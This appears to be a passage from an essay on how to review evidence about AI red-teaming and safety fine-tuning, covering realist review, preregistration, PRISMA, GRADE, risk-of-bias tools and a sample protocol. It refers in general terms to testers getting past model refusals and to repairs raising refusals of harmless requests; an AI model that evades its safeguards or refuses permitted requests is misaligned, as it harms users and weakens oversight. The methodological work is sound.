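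The line between the two isn't always clear. Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low repair rate for AI largely to flaws inside the language models, which customers often can't fix directly. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he advises companies not to wait for the model's developer and to limit the damage by blocking the model's access to data. This is a vendor's explanation, but if it is right, many customers who left a flaw in place weren't careless. The theory that they would repair whatever the testers found didn't fit their situation. The theory that customers restrict the model while its developer repairs it would need a separate test.

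A **realist review** is designed for questions like this. It grew out of work by two British social scientists, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, who argued in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997) that evaluators should ask what works for whom, in what circumstances and why. Realist reviewers look for combinations of context (the setting), mechanism (how people respond to what the programme offers them) and outcome (what results).

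One of their examples is security cameras in car parks. Cameras might reduce theft because thieves expect to get caught. They might also reassure drivers, so that more people use the car park and thieves have more witnesses to worry about. The second mechanism can do little in a car park that is already full all day. An average over many car parks would hide this, but a reviewer who had written down the mechanism would know which car parks to compare.

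The weather software case can be set out in the same way. The context was a finished product and managers who wanted to ship it. The mechanism was that a finding about the basic design threatened their plans, so they put pressure on the testers. The outcome was that the testers were ordered to stop and the flaw remained. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming earlier in development, before so much money has gone into the design. On this account, the same testers with the same finding would have met less resistance six months earlier. A realist reviewer would look for projects that tested early and check whether more of their findings led to repairs.

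Some developers also test for compliance. One interviewee described working from a government-supplied list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A developer in that position might fix every finding and still do little about harms that involve none of the listed words. The condition "the developer fixes what testers find" would then be met, and the outcome would be disappointing because of what the testers were told to look for.

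Realist reviewers rely heavily on judgement. They decide which features of a setting count as its context, and they often have to infer mechanisms that nobody observed directly, such as a manager's motives. An imaginative reviewer can therefore find a context that explains any result.

### Does "it would have worked if" excuse any failure?

A defender of red-teaming can always say that a failed exercise would have worked if the developer had fixed more flaws, fixed them sooner, or hired better testers. If the defender may add a new condition after every failure, no evidence can count against red-teaming.

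The way people define red-teaming makes its failures easier to excuse. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) describes most exercises on generative AI as having four steps, the last of which is analysing the evidence to mitigate the bad behaviour and test future models. If mitigation is part of the definition, an exercise that led to no fixes doesn't count as red-teaming, so it can't count as a failure of red-teaming either. A reviewer should define the exercise by what the testers do and treat repairs as a separate step that may not follow.

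The condition also has to be stated before the results are known. In an October 2023 policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues wrote that red-teaming in general works when the people in charge have committed plans and resources to dealing with the results, and doesn't work when these are missing. They want the staff, resources and governance structures in place before the exercise starts. A reviewer can therefore apply this condition to later exercises without inventing an excuse after the fact. The brief draws on fieldwork, interviews and other research, but it offers the condition as a recommendation and doesn't measure how much meeting it reduces harm.

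"Fixes what it finds" is still too vague to check. It might mean every finding or only the serious ones, and Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, accept that an organisation need not address every risk. It also needs a deadline. Cyentia Institute reports that the fastest security teams resolve half of their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249. If teams work at a steady rate, the share resolved after t days is

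1 − 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the number of days it takes to resolve half. Thirty days after the test, the fast teams will have resolved about 88% of their serious findings and the slow ones about 8%. If the product goes on sale on day 30, a review that checks for fixes a year later will record the condition as met for many flaws that customers lived with for months.

It can also be hard to tell when an AI flaw has been fixed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends treating unpatchable AI vulnerabilities as classes and recording each version of an attack as a separate vulnerability. Suppose testers got past a model's refusals with 40 prompts that all used the same trick. After the repair, all 40 fail, but 30 of 40 new prompts using the same trick succeed. The developer has fixed the 40 findings, but most of the class remains unfixed. To check whether the condition was met, testers have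 to attack the repaired system with new prompts as well as the old ones. Majumdar and colleagues also want developers to verify that a repair hasn't created new problems, and they call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" if it lacks this cycle of tracking, repairing and checking.

An executive's statement that the company fixed everything is poor evidence that it did. In the survey behind the pentesting report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of the people who do the security work agreed. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up for red-teaming exercises would produce better evidence, since it includes questions about who is in charge of carrying out each remedy, how they will evaluate it and who will hold them to account.

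Once the condition is defined, the reviewer can report how often it holds, and should put that figure next to the effect. A measure that lowers harm by 30 points for the one developer in a hundred who follows up lowers it by 0.3 points on average. A supporter can still truthfully say that the measure works when developers fix what it finds. Anyone deciding whether to require it everywhere should give more weight to the 0.3, unless they also have a way to get more developers to make the repairs. For example, raising the share who make them from 3 in 10 to 8 in 10 would raise the average reduction from 9 points to 24, if the new repairs worked as well as the old ones.

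A review should also include the cost of meeting the condition. Suppose an exercise costs $100,000 and the repairs another $400,000. A developer who makes the repairs spends $500,000 to get the full 30-point effect, or about $16,700 per percentage point. Counting only the exercise would put the figure at about $3,300. If three of the ten developers make the repairs, the ten together spend $2.2 million for a total of 90 points, or about $24,400 per point. Red-teaming could still be good value at that price, but real figures are scarce. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and none came with a full account of its own cost, let alone the cost of the repairs. Repairs can also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which a reviewer should take into account.

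## Which review standards would reduce these errors?

Medical researchers have written standards to guard against most of the errors described so far. Each standard covers only part of a review, so reviewers can follow one exactly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

| Standard | What reviewers do | Error it reduces | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered protocol | Publish their plan before they see the results | Changing the rules to suit the findings | Turn a poor plan into a good one |
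| PRISMA 2020 | Report how they searched, selected and analysed | Hidden gaps in the search and unexplained exclusions | Make the methods sound |
| AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS | Judge a finished review | Relying on a review with weak methods | Supply the evidence that a weak review missed |
| SWiM | Explain how they combined results without averaging effects | Unstated vote counting and selective description | Measure an effect that the studies didn't measure |
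| GRADE | Grade the certainty of each conclusion | Presenting weak or loosely related evidence as strong | Remove the need for judgement |
| Living review | Update the review on a stated schedule | Verdicts about systems that nobody uses any more | Produce new studies |

### Deciding before seeing the results

Reviewers register a protocol by putting a dated copy of their question, search, inclusion rules and planned analysis in a public archive before they start. None of the five AI safety reviews compared earlier mentions a registered protocol.

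Mai and colleagues, who reviewed research on AI routing rather than safety, kept a public record of their changes. After screening began, they narrowed one inclusion rule to exclude papers that used a routing method without evaluating it. This removed 3,031 of the 6,878 records still in the review. The change may well have been sensible, but reviewers could also use a change of that size to drop unwelcome results. Because the team archived both wordings and the counts, sceptical readers can examine what changed.

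Researchers can register individual studies too. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers who published before 2000 had not registered their trials in advance, but all those who published later had used ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where they had to name their main outcome beforehand.

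| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000, not registered in advance | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Researchers who have named their main outcome can't replace it later with a more flattering one. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present that as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the earlier 57%.

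This before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They checked some alternatives and found that researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), and that companies had helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

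The earlier trials also often had an easier target, but this explains little of the drop in the share of trials showing a benefit. On a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate measure as their main outcome, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing many deaths. Among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and blood clots, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

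The 8% may be specific to this funder's heart trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, which they accept based on the study's plan and publish whatever the results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study comparing psychology papers from the same period, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format and may prefer Registered Reports for ideas they doubt.

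*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) calls for AI conferences to require preregistration, which means registering a study's predictions and methods before running it. It also calls for larger samples and the publication of negative results. Its evidence comes from other fields. In cancer biology, for example, a replication project managed to repeat 50 of 193 experiments, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than the originals. This is a good reason to distrust unregistered findings, but it doesn't show how much preregistration would improve AI research. The paper also reports that researchers who preregister find the process stressful and slower but still recommend it.

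Preregistration may be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years, whereas a team can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register it as a prediction. Cheating would be harder if someone outside the team withheld the test requests until the team had registered its prediction.

### Reporting a review and judging it

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that reviewers should report, several of which would expose selection bias. Reviewers should give the full search for every database, say how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently, and cite studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, explaining why. They should also report changes to the protocol, competing interests, and how they assessed missing results.

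The PRISMA items are primarily for reviews of health treatments, but Page and colleagues consider them applicable to social and educational programmes too. Reviewers who treat red-teaming as a measurement could also use the PRISMA extension for studies of diagnostic tests.

According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a report should contain enough detail for readers to assess how trustworthy the review is and for others to repeat or update it. But a fully reported review can still be a bad one. Page and colleagues say that PRISMA isn't a guide to conducting a review and shouldn't be used to judge a review's quality. The 2026 review of algorithmic red-teaming reported following PRISMA, yet its query was far too broad. Printing the query did allow readers to see the problem.

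AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are tools for judging the review itself. AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions. Its designers treat seven as critical, including whether the reviewers had a protocol, searched adequately and considered risk of bias when interpreting the results. A review with more than one critical flaw gets the lowest rating, "critically low". With ROBIS, the assessor examines the inclusion criteria, the search and selection of studies, the data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis, then judges the review's overall risk of bias.

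These tools would have caught several problems in the AI safety reviews described earlier, but they are better suited to reviews that claim to show what works than to reviews that map a field. A review can also score well when its underlying studies are weak, for example because they all used a poor judge.

### How sure is the conclusion?

SWiM ("synthesis without meta-analysis") is a reporting guideline for reviews that don't pool effect sizes. Reviewers who follow it explain how they grouped the studies, which measure they used to compare them, how they combined the results and why they gave some results more prominence. Readers can then tell whether "most studies found a benefit" refers to statistical significance, the direction of the effect or the reviewers' impression. As with PRISMA, a review can follow SWiM and still use a poor method, though readers may be able to see that it did.

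Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence for a single conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. In medicine, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for serious concerns about risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias.

Indirectness is probably the most useful of these for AI safety. Evidence is indirect when the population, intervention, comparison or outcome in the studies differs from the one in the question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether further refusal training will protect a large commercial chatbot against attackers who adapt. The available studies tested a seven-billion-parameter model against fixed attacks, compared it with a model that had no safety training, and measured attack success rather than harm. This evidence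 is indirect in all four respects, even if the studies were large and careful.

Reviewers should lower the rating only for differences they judge would change the effect, and ideally they should say what evidence they relied on. Fixed attacks are a good reason for concern, for instance, because some safeguards that stopped them did almost nothing against attackers who adapted.

Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE to machine learning and rated the certainty of eight findings from their 2,289 reports. They rated one finding, about how routers usually choose among components, as moderate, three as low, and four as very low. Every claim that one family of methods outperformed another in some respect was among those rated low or very low. Collecting thousands of papers didn't solve the main problems behind these ratings, which were that researchers had picked their own baselines, many comparisons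 had a high risk of bias, and some outcomes were missing.

Their ratings also show how much depends on judgement. According to the text, comparative claims start at low certainty, but according to the caption of the ratings table, all ratings start at high. The best-supported comparative claim ended at low despite concerns about bias and indirectness. Two deductions from high would give that rating, but a claim that started at low should have ended at very low.

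A certainty rating helps readers only if the wording of the conclusion agrees with it. Mai and colleagues title one of their main findings "Transferable fixes that have not transferred", then rate the certainty that those fixes would transfer as very low. Someone who skims the headings will draw a much firmer conclusion than the evidence supports.

### Keeping up with new models

Models often change faster than reviewers can finish a review. A living review partly addresses this problem. Reviewers repeat the search on a stated schedule, add new studies as they appear, and say in advance when a new result will change the conclusion and when they will stop updating.

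Frequent updates raise the risk of a false positive. If a measure does nothing and reviewers test the accumulated evidence once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test it at five equally spaced updates, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. Reviewers can use a stricter threshold or, more simply, report the estimate and its interval at each update without announcing a verdict whenever the result is statistically significant.

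If the question concerns a training method rather than one product, reviewers can keep older studies when a new model is released and lower the certainty of the findings for models that no study has covered. AI researchers can also repeat a study much faster than doctors can repeat a clinical trial, because a team that saved its requests and code can run the same test on a new model within days. But measuring the effect of safety fine-tuning requires a version of the model without it, and outsiders can rarely get one for a commercial system.

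### Standards written for AI

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research on AI safety and alignment. Under the first seven, researchers should register their plans and release their materials, report all results and conflicts of interest, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, arrange independent verification, maintain their data and models so others can use them, invite adversarial criticism, and keep a register of uncertainties. Navaie gives two versions of the eighth principle. In one table it is "epistemic hygiene", which means labeling speculation clearly, and in the scoring guide it is "decision relevance", which means explaining what decisions the results can support.

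The duties increase with the stakes. An exploratory paper only needs to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts. A result that a company uses to justify releasing a model should meet all eight principles unless there is a documented safety reason not to.

Navaie tested the scoring guide on eight influential papers published between 2017 and 2023, giving each principle a score of 0, 1 or 2. A second person scored three of the papers. They agreed on about 20 of the 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

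κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Weighted kappa penalises a two-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement. A kappa of 0.79 is good, but the audit covered only three papers. Even if the 24 scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the raw agreement runs from about 64% to 93%. The audit was also done in-house, so it doesn't show that outsiders would apply the guide the same way.

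Navaie's scores only partly support the paper's conclusion that independent verification and uncertainty accounting scored near zero in every group. Uncertainty accounting did, but independent verification averaged 0.75 for the four papers on training from human ratings and scored 1 for the papers on robustness and on the internal workings of models. Full reporting is a better example of a weakness shared by every group, since every paper scored zero for it. This is worrying because reviewers depend on full reporting more than on most of the other principles, but eight papers chosen for variety can't show how common the problem is.

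Researchers can also meet any of these requirements in form only, for example by publishing an "uncertainty register" that lists nothing important or releasing software that doesn't run. Navaie proposes random checks of published materials and a lottery that selects some high-stakes claims for independent testing. If a conference checked 5% of its papers at random, a team that published ten papers there would have about a 40% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Whether this deterred anyone would depend on how thorough the checks were and what happened to teams that failed. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, and Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs validation.

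Another set of standards covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) organises 33 guidelines for these trials under five principles. Some address problems that drug trials seldom face, such as people in the control group using a chatbot anyway or a developer updating the model halfway through. The paper recommends keeping the model version fixed and treating each study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

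It also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. With this threshold, a study needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. The extra cost may be worthwhile when a government will rely on the result, but it would make these expensive studies even rarer.

Such trials could fill a gap in the evidence on safety fine-tuning. Researchers could randomly give people a model with or without the training and see how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The result would be a closer measure of real harm than a judge's scores of the model's answers. However, the guidelines don't cover tests in which researchers only send prompts to a model, and most of the evidence described so far comes from such tests.

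### Reviewing with the help of AI

Mai and colleagues used language models to help screen 13,884 records and extract data. Two people then independently checked the eligibility of every record and agreed on 92.5% of them. Given how many records each accepted, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was (0.925 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501), or 0.85. A third person settled the 1,040 records on which they disagreed.

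Extraction was harder to assess. When the data extracted from 150 reports were checked, 96.8% of the fields were found accurate. But two independent extractions of 119 reports agreed on the family of methods for only 69% of them. People may be more likely to accept a plausible answer they are shown than to reach it themselves. Reviewers who use AI should therefore extract some of the data without seeing the model's answers.

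The paper also gives two accounts of its pilot test of the risk-of-bias tool. In one passage, the agreement (an overall kappa of 0.66) comes from automated evaluations, and in another it comes from two independent reviewers. Readers can't tell whether the figure measures agreement between people or the consistency of a program.

AI tools may also inherit publication bias. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes this argument about systems that automate scientific research. If 92% of the findings in a literature appear successful and only 36% hold up, the literature overstates success by 56 percentage points. Chauhan argues that AI systems will widen this gap because they retrieve favourable papers more readily, summarise them too confidently, and reward fluent and novel claims. Assigning these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 gives

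1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan calculated the factor of 2.18 from three multipliers that were chosen with related research in mind, not measured. Any three multipliers above 1 will produce amplification. Lee also argues that language models absorb a positive bias from published science, but acknowledges that this is untested and proposes testing it by asking models to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials.

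An AI search tool may favour defence papers or attack papers depending on the wording of the request, as a keyword search does. Papers with no clear result may use quite different words from either. Reviewers can word the request both ways and test the tool on a list of known studies that includes successes, failures and unclear results. They should report how many of each kind the tool missed, because a tool that finds 95% of relevant papers can still distort a review if the missing 5% are mostly failures.

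### A protocol for one question

Reviewers asking whether a safety fine-tuning method reduces harmful compliance could combine these standards in a short protocol and register it before searching for studies.

Reviewers first define the comparison as the same starting model, trained the same way but without the safety method. The main outcome is the share of harmful requests the model complies with on a single try, and a required second outcome is the share of harmless requests it refuses. They also decide what result would count as useful. For example, the method might have to halve compliance with harmful requests while raising refusals of harmless requests by no more than two percentage points.

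Reviewers search journal databases, conference proceedings, preprints and the forums where safety researchers publish. They also search developers' system cards and technical reports and the publications of outside testing organisations. They ask developers and researchers who have published attack or defence papers for unpublished results, and report how many replied. They apply the same inclusion criteria and appraisal to company reports as to journal articles.

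Reviewers search for the method's name or one of its variants together with at least one term from either literature: "refusal", "safety training", "alignment", "defence", "jailbreak", "attack success", "red-teaming" or "harmful compliance". They also search for the names of models trained with the method, because an attack paper may name the model that the attack broke without describing how it was trained.

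They then look through every paper that cites the original description of the method, without filtering by keyword. Mai and colleagues did filter by keyword. Of the 40,123 records they retrieved from citation links, ten matched their search terms and one was included in the review. They acknowledge that the filter may have missed relevant studies that use different vocabulary, which citation searching is supposed to find.

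Some results will be too dangerous to publish in full. Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure: fully public, public with dangerous details removed, available to vetted outsiders, and delayed. A committee would publicly record that something had been withheld, what kind of material it was and when it would reconsider. Reviewers would then know that a result was missing, even if they never saw the attack itself. If a vetted member of the review team can see the figures, the review can include them without the attack prompts. Otherwise, it should list the study as withheld and show how the verdict would change if the result were unfavourable.

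Two people screen each paper independently and then appraise each study. Mai and colleagues found no standard tool for machine-learning papers and built one with six domains, which can be adapted to safety fine-tuning:

| Domain | Question | High risk of bias if |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Did both versions of the model have the same training apart from the safety method? | The protected model also had other improvements |
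| Attacks | Did both versions face equally strong attacks with the same number of tries? | The team tuned the attacks only on the unprotected version |
| Judge | Did people check the judge's decisions on both versions? | Nobody checked, or its errors differed between versions |
| Repetition | Did the team repeat the training with different random seeds? | It trained once and reports a small difference |
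| Test data | Did the team keep the test requests out of the training data? | The same requests, or close copies, appear in both |
| Reporting | Did the team report every planned attack, model and outcome? | It left out harmless refusals or unsuccessful tests |

A study is rated at high overall risk of bias if it is rated high in any domain. Mai and colleagues used a less strict rule, in which repetition didn't affect the overall rating. They rated 51% of the comparisons as low risk, although only 25% of the reports gave repeated runs or a measure of variation. If a low rating had required repetition, that share could not have exceeded 25%. Repetition should count because changing the random seed in safety fine-tuning has shifted harmful compliance by nine points.

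Reviewers record the conditions that might change the effect: the model's size and version, its earlier safety training, whether attackers could adapt, the number of tries, the language of the requests, any later fine-tuning, and signs that the model recognised the test. If the method's supporters say it works only under certain conditions, reviewers also record whether each one was met, not met or not reported.

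Under these standards, reviewers pool results only if the studies measured the same quantity and used a judge that people had checked. They analyze fixed and adaptive attacks separately, using a random-effects model within each group, and calculate a prediction interval only if the group has at least five studies. If pooling isn't justified, they follow the Synthesis Without Meta-analysis (SWiM) guideline and report the range and direction of the results.

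Several results from one paper shouldn't count as separate studies. If a team tests ten models with the same requests and judge, its results will share many of the same errors. With m equally precise results and a correlation of r between their errors, the results carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For ten results and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Reviewers who treated them as ten studies would make the margin of error far too narrow. They can average the results within each paper first or use a statistical model that allows for the correlation.

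Finally, the protocol fixes the form of the verdict. It must state the effect, the conditions, the number of studies and the certainty, and it may not say simply that the method "works". With invented figures, it might read:

> On open chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, the method lowered compliance with harmful requests by 15 to 35 percentage points against fixed attacks (seven studies, moderate certainty). Against attackers who adapted, it lowered compliance by 0 to 10 points (three studies, low certainty). Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1 to 6 points in the four studies that measured them (low certainty). No study tested the method on a model that customers had fine-tuned further.

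The same wording goes in the abstract, with the date of the last search.
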